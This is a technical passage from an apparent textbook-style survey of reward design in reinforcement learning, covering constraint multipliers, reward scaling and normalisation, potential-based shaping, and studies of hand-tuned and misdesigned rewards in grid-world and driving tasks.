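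| Update | λ and collisions, η = 0.1 | λ and collisions, η = 0.5 | λ and collisions, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| 1 | 0.60 and 8.8 | 3 and 4 | 6 and 0 |
| 2 | 1.08 and 7.8 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 6 |
| 3 | 1.46 and 7.1 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| 4 | 1.77 and 6.5 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 6 |

In the first update at η = 0.1, ten collisions exceed the limit by 6, so λ rises by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The correct penalty is 3, which the middle column reaches in one update. With the small step, the robot is still above 4.1 collisions after 18 updates. With the large step, it alternates between two and six forever. Its long-run average during training meets the limit of four, but a designer who stops at the wrong moment deploys a robot with six collisions a day.

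The right step size depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies the delivery rewards by 100, the correct penalty becomes 300, and a step size of 0.5 closes only 1 per cent of the remaining gap at each update. A fixed penalty of 3 would now allow about 9.9 collisions a day, but the limit of four needs no rescaling and still holds once the multiplier has settled.

Choosing a limit also determines how much return the robot gives up to avoid one more collision. That amount is about 3 units at a limit of four collisions a day, 4 at a limit of two, and 2 at a limit of six. The designer still has to judge how much return to give up for fewer collisions, but can express that judgement in collisions per day, which makes it easier to discuss and test.

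Some limits are impossible to meet. If even the most careful policy has five collisions a day, the collision count always exceeds a limit of four and λ grows without bound. The delivery reward then matters less and less, and the agent learns only to avoid collisions. A designer who sees λ keep rising has to decide whether the agent needs more training or the limit is too low.

### Oscillation and violations in training

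The agent and the multiplier usually learn at the same time, so λ responds to the costs of a policy that is still changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the basic update to integral control in engineering, because λ accumulates past violations. If costs stay above the limit for a long time, λ can rise far too high, and it falls only after the agent has spent time being too cautious.

PID Lagrangian methods, introduced by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, also respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It treats the basic and PID updates as special cases and reports less oscillation. These controllers improve the search for the penalty but add settings of their own to choose.

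Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the square of the violation. If the delivery robot also loses 0.25 times the squared excess over four collisions, its best policy at λ = 0 has seven collisions instead of ten. A step size of 1, which caused endless oscillation before, now raises λ to exactly 3 in one update. The coefficient of 0.25 suits this example, but other tasks would need a different one.

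*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds that the augmented form reduces swings in the multiplier and reaches the safety threshold faster than the standard form. In the paper's training-time comparison on Safety Gym, the full method, which uses a diffusion model as the policy, took 28.6 seconds, while a standard Lagrangian method took 10.5 seconds.

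*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. It reports higher returns and fewer violations than earlier methods on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The designer no longer chooses the penalty for each state but still chooses how quickly the penalties change, through settings such as the multiplier's learning rate (0.00001, a tenth of the rate used elsewhere in the algorithm) and the interval between multiplier updates (200).

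Even when the multiplier works as intended, it limits harm only at the end of training, and only on average. An agent that starts with no penalty has to break the limit before λ can rise. Oh and colleagues tested four methods on a simulated car. One of the two unfiltered methods, Constrained Policy Optimization, solves a constrained MDP by updating the policy in small steps meant to respect the limit. It had the most violations of the four after 100,000 training steps in the goal-driving task, and the second most after 150,000 steps in the circling task. It also took much longer to converge.

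Oh and colleagues also point out that a limit on expected cost permits rare catastrophes. A robot that collides four times every day has the same average as one that collides 40 times on one day in ten and never on the others. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the designer can set the limit to zero, but then there may be no finite multiplier large enough to enforce it.

### Scoring a run by its best and worst moments

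The multiplier is needed because rewards and costs are added together, which lets a large gain offset a small harm. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, avoid the addition. The designer supplies two functions of the state. The first, r, is positive only inside the goal, and the second, q, is positive only outside the hazards. Both could be distances in metres from the boundary. The value of a run is

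min{highest r during the run, lowest q during the run}.

The value is positive exactly when the agent reaches the goal and never enters a hazard. Suppose one run gets 0.2 metres inside the goal and comes no closer than 0.5 metres to a hazard. Its value is 0.2. Another run gets 3 metres inside the goal but goes 0.1 metres into a hazard, so its value is −0.1. Adding the two numbers for each run would give 0.7 and 2.9, which would rank the second run higher.

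Multiplying r by 100 changes the first value to 0.5 and leaves the second at −0.1. In a deterministic environment, no positive scaling of r or q can make a failed run better than a successful one, so the designer need not balance them. The scales still affect the choice between two successful runs, and if success is impossible, they determine which failure the agent prefers.

These values need their own Bellman equation. For the simpler task of avoiding hazards only until the goal, the optimal value of a state s is

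V(s) = min{q(s), max{r(s), best V among the next states}}.

The agent either counts the goal it has reached or continues to a better state, and its current margin from the hazards caps the result. This simpler version ignores what happens after the agent reaches the goal. For example, an aircraft could reach its target airspace on a course that makes a crash inevitable.

Sharpless and colleagues therefore first calculate the best safety margin the agent could keep forever from each state. They then replace r(s) with the smaller of r(s) and this margin, so a goal state counts only if the agent can remain safe afterwards. The agent also needs to remember its highest r and lowest q so far, because the right action can depend on whether it has already reached the goal.

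Sharpless and colleagues tested their method on four simulated systems, including a hopping robot and an F-16 aircraft, against ten other algorithms, several of them Lagrangian. Each task was either to reach a goal while always avoiding hazards or to reach two goals. Across 1,000 test runs in each setting, the method ranked first or second in every task. Most of the other algorithms often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both in the harder environments. The researchers report that their method needed little or no tuning.

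The theory assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the agent has to average the values, and magnitudes matter again. For example, an action that leads to a value of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 averages 0.8, so it beats an action that always leads to 0.5, even though the second action never fails. In tests on a running robot with random disturbances up to a moderate level, the method's peak success rate at reaching a goal safely was 8 to 22 per cent ahead of the next best method. At the highest level of disturbance, all the methods did equally badly. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they are better evidence of what the method can achieve than of what a designer should expect.

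### Limits that must hold at every moment

Some limits must hold on every run, not just on average. For example, a car can never use more fuel than it has. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) study constraints under which the total cost so far must never exceed the budget, at any step of any possible run. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-complete even when the environment has one state, two actions and no randomness.

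Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. At each step, the agent either takes an item or leaves it. Taking it earns the item's value as a reward and adds its weight to the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. With two such constraints and a general environment, it is NP-hard even to find a policy, however low its reward, that respects both budgets. These results apply when the designer knows the environment completely, and no choice of reward sizes could remove them.

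A strict budget also produces jumps like those at a switching point. Suppose the only item is worth 10 and weighs 5. With a budget of 5 the best return is 10, and with a budget of 4.99 it is 0. If the limit applied only to the expected weight, the agent could take the item with probability 0.998 and earn 9.98 on average. Choosing at random doesn't help under a strict budget, because every possible outcome has to stay within it.

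The problem becomes manageable when costs take few distinct values. McMahan and Zhu add the total cost so far to the state and allow only actions that cannot break the budget at the next step. Ordinary training then finds the best policy without a multiplier or penalty. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 25, there are at most 26 possible totals, so an environment with 1,000 states grows to at most 26,000. Recording costs to three decimal places raises the number of possible totals to 25,001.

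For finer costs, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a coarser scale. When the largest possible cost is not too large relative to the budget or the size of the problem, this efficiently finds a policy whose return is at least as high as that of the best policy that never exceeds the budget, but the policy it finds may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount. A designer who cannot accept any excess can first lower the budget by that amount, although even a slightly smaller budget can sharply reduce the return.

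## How reward size affects the speed of learning

Even when a reward function makes the right policy optimal, the agent may need far too much experience to find that policy. The ratios between the rewards affect how fast it learns, and so does their overall scale, even though multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is optimal.

### Correct rewards that differ in speed

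Sowerby and colleagues drew ten million random reward functions for the Russell and Norvig grid, and about 5,000 of them made the target policy optimal. They trained an agent on each of these for 10,000 steps with Q-learning, which estimates the return from every action in every state and prefers the action with the highest estimate. They counted the steps on which the preferred action matched the target policy, because comparing total reward across different reward functions would have been misleading. The counts differed widely, although all of these functions eventually lead to the same policy.

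One reason is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In Gao's layout of the grid, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, turning back from the third cell of the top row is worth only 0.0188 more than taking the shortcut under the usual rewards. If the agent underestimates turning back by 0.01 and overestimates the shortcut by 0.01, it wrongly prefers the shortcut.

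Learning speed also depends on how far ahead the agent has to look. Sowerby and colleagues define the subjective discount of a reward function as the lowest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal there and at every value up to the task's actual discount factor. When the subjective discount is low, the agent can identify the right action from the rewards of the next few steps. Among the random reward functions, a low subjective discount was a reliable sign of fast learning.

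Their linear program uses both ideas. It maximises δ, the smallest action gap in any state, and its extra condition repeats the inequalities at a lower discount factor. The lowest subjective discount among the random functions was about 0.55, while the program achieved one close to zero. With the computed rewards, Q-learning preferred the target action on 88,364 of the first 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 with the usual rewards. This gain is modest for a method that needs a fully known environment. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest possible one.

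Sowerby and colleagues also used a corridor of 60 states, with the agent at one end, the goal at the other and γ at 0.95. They compared a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Both make walking straight to the goal optimal, but the agent learned faster with the −1 step penalty. Koenig and Simmons had explained this in 1993 for Q-learning that starts with every estimate at zero. They showed that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but grows at most with the square of that number under the step penalty.

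The smallest action gap is 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty, but this can't fully explain the difference in learning speed. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would also give a gap of 0.0485, but it would multiply every estimate by 20, so the agent would make exactly the same choices as before.

The rest of the effect on learning speed comes from the agent's starting value estimates. A penalty of 1 per step with estimates that start at 0 is equivalent to a goal reward of 20 with estimates that start at 20. In both cases, every untried action looks as good as reaching the goal. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries others. With a goal reward and estimates that start at 0, all actions look equal until the agent reaches the goal by chance.

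Intermediate rewards don't always speed up learning. When Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state and set the penalty there to 0.7 instead of 1, the agent learned more slowly than with a reward at the goal and no subgoals. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal, as in the linear program's solution.

### Designing informative rewards

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) calls rewards informative when they speed up learning, and treats finding them as an optimisation problem. A teacher looks for the reward function that scores highest on a measure of informativeness. The policy this function produces must be optimal under the original reward, and a person must be able to understand the function, which is easier if only a few states carry a reward. In one version the teacher designs the rewards once, and in another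 it revises them as the agent's policy changes.

The teacher in these two versions already knows the optimal policy and its value function, so the method makes a known solution easier to learn rather than finding a new one. Devidze also proposes a version without a teacher, in which the agent learns its own extra rewards and receives bonuses for exploring. Earlier methods of this sort could not adjust anything until the agent received a non-zero reward, which is a serious limitation when rewards are very sparse.

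### Shaping with a potential

A designer who doesn't know the solution can still add hints without changing the best policy by using potential-based shaping, the subject of Ng and colleagues' 1999 theorem. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the discounted additions over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Later terms cancel in the same way, so after T moves the total is γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run ends in a state where Φ is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true of a run that never ends, provided Φ is bounded, because γ^T approaches zero. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

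Suppose state A is two moves from a goal with a reward of 1, state B is one move from the goal, and γ is 0.9. An ordinary progress bonus gives 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for each move away. The potential is 1 at A, 2 at B and 0 at the goal.

| Behaviour, starting at A | Goal reward only | With the progress bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to the goal | 0.90 | 2.80 | −0.10 |
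| Back and forth between A and B forever | 0 | 5.26 | −1.00 |

With the progress bonus, the agent gets the highest return by never reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping adds 0.8 for moving from A to B but subtracts 1.1 for moving back, so the agent gains nothing extra by moving back and forth between them. Reaching the goal then returns 0.90 more than pacing, the same difference as with no shaping.

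The size of the potential Φ still affects learning. For Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on the agent's choices as starting every estimate in state s at Φ(s). Φ is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, and the agent needs time to correct a bad guess.

The ideal guess is the optimal value function, which is 0.9 at A and 1 at B. The shaped reward is then 0 for moving from A to B or from B to the goal, and −0.19 for moving from B back to A, so the agent can pick the right action from the immediate reward alone. Devidze notes that a potential matching the optimal values can be as informative as possible, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

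If the designer makes this potential 100 times too large, retreating from B gives a reward of −19 and finishing gives −99. An untrained agent at B prefers to retreat, and it switches to finishing only after learning that A has a value of −89.1. Finishing is still optimal, with a value of −99 compared with −99.19 for retreating, but the agent has to detect a difference of 0.19 between two large numbers.

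### Multiplying every reward by ten

The overall scale of the rewards makes no difference when an agent keeps its estimates in a table that starts at zero, but most modern agents use neural networks. Suppose a move earns a reward of 1, the network's estimate is 2.5 for the current state and 2 for the next, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the estimates eventually grow about tenfold too.

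1. The target is the reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state. It rises from 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to 28.
2. The error is the target minus the current estimate, and it rises from 0.3 to 3. A table with a step size of 0.1 would move its estimate by 0.03 or 0.3, which closes a tenth of the distance in both cases.
3. In a network, the updates to the last layer grow tenfold. This is appropriate, because its weights also have to be ten times as large. The updates to the lower layers depend on the error multiplied by those weights, so they grow a hundredfold. For these layers the rescaling works like a learning rate 100 times as high.
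4. If the algorithm clips errors to between −1 and 1, the error of 0.3 is unaffected but the error of 3 becomes 1. The estimate then covers a third as much of the remaining distance in each update. Here the rescaling works like a lower learning rate.
5. If the agent also receives an entropy bonus for keeping its choices random, the bonus now counts for a tenth as much. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the agent at the fork chose the far goal 74 per cent of the time. It now does so 99.998 per cent of the time, and with rewards a tenth of the original size it would do so 53 per cent of the time.

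*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that doubling the targets a network is trained to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers for no good reason. Targets ten times larger therefore make those updates a hundred times larger. Large updates can push a deep network toward weights that give high error, and very small ones make learning slow.

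Many agents use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its gradients. This cancels much of the effect of reward scale. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) examined Adam on 12 Atari games and found that losses above about 1 all led to updates of roughly the same size, while smaller losses led to smaller updates. A tenfold increase in reward can therefore have almost no effect on the updates if the losses are already large, but make them larger if the losses are small.

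### Clipping rewards

A designer could adjust the learning rate and the entropy bonus for each task, but researchers who train one agent on many tasks want the algorithm to do this automatically. The simplest method is to clip rewards, so that anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below −1 becomes −1. DQN, a 2015 system that learned many Atari games with the same settings, clipped rewards this way.

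Clipping can change the task because it makes rewards of 1 and 100 equal. At the fork, the far goal's reward of 100 at ten steps is worth 34.9, and the near goal's reward of 1 at five steps is worth 0.59. After clipping, the far goal is worth only 0.35, so the agent goes to the near one. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed that an agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, while one trained on the unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

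Schaul and colleagues report that clipping rewards makes some games, such as *Bowling* and *Skiing*, impossible to solve. Even so, clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the other scaling methods they tested on a standard agent. In many Atari games, collecting as many rewards as possible of any size happens to be a good strategy, but a designer has no reason to expect this to be true of a new task.

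### Rescaling the targets

PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in place of clipping, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the network's targets. It tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives the value in the original units.

Updating μ and σ would normally change every prediction, including the correct ones. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time. Suppose the network predicts 3 for some state when μ goes from 0 to 5 and σ from 1 to 10. PopArt changes the last layer so that it outputs −0.2 for that state, which keeps the prediction at 10 × (−0.2) + 5 = 3. The rescaling leaves the task unchanged because the predictions still estimate the original, unscaled returns.

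Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size on each of 57 Atari games. With the real rewards and no normalisation, the sizes for 95 per cent of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt reduced it to less than two. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 games. It did worse on some others, partly because the real rewards made a different strategy attractive. In *Time Pilot* it learned to shoot a mothership quickly for a large reward, but the clipped agent earned more points over a whole game by shooting anything that moved. Both agents used a γ of 0.99, so they looked only about a dozen seconds ahead.

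An extreme reward can also distort the running statistics. In *Asterix*, the score counter resets to zero at one million points, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt's scale jumped in response and that performance repeatedly collapsed. Their method divides errors by a factor based on the rewards and returns from all of training, so the factor changes more slowly. The method made little difference to a standard agent, which already used Adam and had well-tuned settings. It helped a great deal when one network had to learn ten value functions with different discount factors and reward scales, because the largest errors no longer dominated learning. The researchers ran most games only once.

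PopArt did not remove the need for tuning either. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents on many games and still used an automatic search to set the learning rate and the weight of the entropy bonus.

### Subtracting the average reward

A constant offset in the rewards can slow learning as much as a large scale. If an agent in a task that never ends earns an average reward of r per step, every state's value includes the same term, r/(1 − γ), which doesn't help the agent choose between actions. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the agent cycles through three states, earning 3 once per cycle and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The network has to learn the shared 100 before it can reliably represent the differences of about 1.

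Reward centering subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, so the three values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. In a task where an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers, plain Q-learning at γ = 0.999 learned values of about 1,434, while the centred version learned values of about 0.5 and did not lose performance as γ approached 1. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward greatly changed plain Q-learning's performance but had almost no effect on the centred version. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later tested centering on deep-learning algorithms. In simulated robot tasks, it raised the reward rate by an average of 9 to 158 per cent, depending on the algorithm.

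Reward centering, which subtracts the average reward from each reward, is safe only in tasks that never end. Naik and colleagues warn that if every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the average reward is −1 and centering changes every reward to 0. Every policy then earns the same total reward, even one that wanders forever without reaching the goal.

### Compressing large numbers

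DreamerV3, the agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It handles large numbers with a symmetric logarithm:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

This function turns 1 into 0.69, 100 into 4.62 and −100 into −4.62, and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. A quantity's order of magnitude therefore has much less effect on the network. Unlike clipping, the function has an inverse, so the agent can convert each prediction back to the original units before using it.

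When returns are random, a network trained to predict their symlog can underestimate the average return. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the network learns the average of the symlogs, 0 and 4.62. Inverting that average gives about 9, although the true average return is 50. An agent with this estimate would prefer a guaranteed reward of 10 to the gamble. For rewards and returns, Hafner and colleagues therefore have the network assign probabilities to a set of fixed values, spaced more widely as they get larger. Averaging those values in the original units, weighted by their probabilities, gives the correct 50. The gradient depends only on the probabilities, so a return of a million does not cause larger updates than a return of 1.

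The entropy bonus needs a separate correction. DreamerV3 measures the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides returns by that range if it is above 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore does not affect how much the agent explores when the range is 100. But DreamerV3 does not rescale returns when the range is 0.01, so the same change reduces the bonus to a tenth of its previous weight relative to returns.

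This exception is deliberate. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 episodes and earns 1 for each success, the standard deviation of its returns is about 0.01, so dividing by it would turn a return of 1 into 100. If the agent has never succeeded, the division would magnify small errors in its predictions until they outweighed the bonus that keeps it exploring.

Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and report that DreamerV3 outperformed a wide range of specialised methods. It also collected diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human data. When they removed components one at a time on 14 tasks, return normalisation and the method of predicting rewards and values both mattered on average, though each affected only some tasks. This is good evidence that a designer need not retune an agent for each new reward scale. The researchers took the rewards in these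 tasks as given, so the results don't show whether those rewards were well chosen.

### Recent agents

These methods are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn a model of their environment. Agents that adjust their policy directly commonly normalise the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. They subtract the current batch's average advantage and divide by the standard deviation. (Language-model training often does this within a group of answers to one prompt.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the averages can be unreliable when batches are small. *K-Score* (2026) argues that running averages also cause problems when the reward distribution shifts as the agent improves, and replaces them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing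 quantity through noisy measurements.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives a short proof that normalising returns in this way cancels any positive scaling or constant shift of the rewards. The result for shifts holds only if the constant adds the same total to every return, so it fails when episodes differ in length.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested how reward scale affects Disco103, a learning rule found by computer search that achieved leading results on Atari games. Luo multiplied the rewards in a simple catching game by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and Disco103 scored at least 0.8 (1 is perfect play) at every factor. The rule compresses large values with a function based on the square root, but it also carries a memory from one update to the next. When Luo reset that memory after every update, the rule reached 0.8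 only for factors from 1 to 1,000.

Luo also tested PopArt with A2C, an older algorithm. At a factor of 1,000, PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996. At low factors, scores stayed near zero with or without PopArt. The memory made less difference in a version of the game with a longer horizon, and none in a simplified *Breakout*. These results come from small games, but they suggest that even strong methods handle only a limited range of scales, and that the range depends on the task.

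### The ratios between terms

Normalising the total reward does not change the ratios between its terms. If a collision penalty is too small relative to the delivery reward, it will still be too small after both are divided by the same number.

Normalising each reward term separately changes the ratios between terms according to how much each one varies, rather than how much it matters to the designer. Suppose a robot's delivery reward has a standard deviation of 10, and the robot receives a penalty of 1 for a collision on 1 per cent of its runs. The penalty term has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so scaling both terms to the same standard deviation makes collisions count about 100 times as much relative to deliveries. If the robot becomes more careful and collides on only 0.1 per cent of runs, the penalty term varies less, and normalisation increases the relative penalty for each collision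 by another factor of about three.

How a reward is normalised can matter as much as how it is weighted. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to produce reusable solvers for optimisation problems, changed only the formula that normalised one part of its reward and kept the weights fixed. The average pass rate fell from 97.8 to 70.4 per cent. Of the three training runs with the new formula, two passed fewer than 58 per cent of the tests and one passed 98.5 per cent, so a designer who trained only once might have seen no difference.

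## Tuning by hand and its errors

Normalisation leaves the ratios between reward terms to the designer, and most designers find them by trial and error. Knox breaks the usual procedure into four steps:

1. Write down a candidate problem, including its reward function.
2. Pick a learning algorithm to test it with.
3. Train a policy.
4. If the policy isn't right, change the problem, usually the reward, and repeat.

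In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*). Knox and colleagues asked researchers working on self-driving agents about their published rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until the agent drove well enough.

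The policy at step 4 can be bad because the reward favours the wrong behaviour or because the algorithm failed to learn the right one. A designer who only watches the agent cannot easily tell which, and may change a correct reward to make up for a weakness in the algorithm.

### A task with four reward values

Booth and colleagues studied this process in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is to maximize the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

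The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so the designer sets four numbers, for when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The values [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, match the true objective exactly. A designer may also want to reward the agent for not being thirsty, because it has to drink before it can eat.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously reward the wrong thing, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes, varying the discount factor and the learning rate, with ten agents per setting. They scored each reward function by the true objective, summed over all of training.

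Some rewards did well in one setting and badly in another. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents avoided hunger on about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps when γ was 0.8, but on only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. These are averages over 1,000 further runs, so the difference is not due to chance.

Booth and colleagues compared whole rankings of rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 for different discount factors and 0.11 for different learning rates. A tau of 0.12 means that two rankings order about 56 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

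Some disagreement between the rankings for different discount factors is unsurprising, because changing γ can change which policy is optimal. Changing the learning rate can't change the optimal policy, yet the rankings for different learning rates agreed no better. Chance variation probably explains part of the disagreement, since each score averages only ten runs.

The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms, Q-learning and three that use neural networks (A2C, DDQN and PPO), on 107 rewards written by participants in their user study. All 107 made the intended policy optimal in easy layouts. Tau was 0.25 between PPO and A2C and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. In 5,000 episodes, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. They had picked out this reward because its gap was extreme, and the gap narrowed in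 30 further runs, with scores of about 139,000 and 15,000.

They call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward in the contexts where the designer tested it but loses to that reward across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair when a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward. Rewards designed for fast learning, such as those from Sowerby and colleagues' linear program, may be overfitted too, because how fast agents learn from them may depend on the Q-learning settings used in testing.

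For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], the true objective. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox likewise advises keeping shaping rewards in a separate function and plotting both the shaped and true returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return doesn't, the agent is learning to earn shaping rewards without getting better at the task.

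### Rewards that ask for the wrong behaviour

In the user study, 30 people each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. Booth and colleagues call them experts, though an in-depth course was enough to qualify. The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. The ten whose agents performed best earned a $10 bonus.

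Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the true objective as the intended policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

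One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which passes in the first layout and fails in the second. A rough calculation without discounting shows why. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty averages a reward of about 0.45 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, an agent that goes there to eat and returns when thirsty averages about 0.62. If the food is 9 steps away, it often becomes thirsty before it arrives, and its average falls to about 0.39. The best policy is then to stay at the water and never eat, which scores zero on the true objective.

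Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being both hungry and thirsty, so it gets a higher reward. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and it can collect a moderate reward indefinitely by staying at the water. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031. However, the test is easy to fail, because a reward counts as clearly better if it leads by 20,000 over 5,000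 episodes, or only 4 steps per 200-step episode, with any one algorithm. The test also ignores which algorithm the participant had chosen.

The evidence for invalid rewards is stronger because it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm. However, it requires a known true objective, which Hungry-Thirsty has but many real tasks don't.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Even without an agreed objective, a designer can check a reward against a few obvious judgements. Knox and colleagues, for example, compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. They presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return.

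"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examined ten of its 19 driving publications in detail. Nine provided enough information to compare the return for driving and then crashing with the return for staying parked, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven, published with the open driving simulator CARLA, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. It also includes terms for speed and for straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. A car that drives 500 metres and crashes therefore receives about 500, while a parked car receives nothing.

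### How many good drives pay for a crash

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favor the wrong behavior. In an example from Knox, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. An agent that crashes on one drive in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per drive, so it drives rather than staying parked. It would stay parked only if it crashed on more than one drive in six.

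The indifference test finds this tipping point for any reward. If G is the return of each outcome, the agent is indifferent between driving and staying parked when its probability of success, p, satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Rearranging gives the number of successful drives that make up for one crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)].

One of the two rewards that ranked the parked car correctly comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The reward is +1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. If a crossing takes 10 seconds, or 50 steps, a success returns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a crash halfway across returns −10 − 0.25 = −10.25. If staying parked returns 0, setting out scores higher on average as long as the car crashes less than once for every 10.25/0.5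 = 20.5 successful crossings. With crossings of 50 metres, and counting the half-crossing before the crash, that limit is about one crash per kilometre.

The number of successful crossings that make up for a crash depends on the return the designer assigns to a parked car. If the car waits at the intersection and incurs the step cost until the 20-second time limit, its return is −1, and only 6.2 successful crossings make up for a crash. If its return is 0, a designer who accepts at most one crash per 10,000 successful crossings would need a collision penalty of about 5,000.

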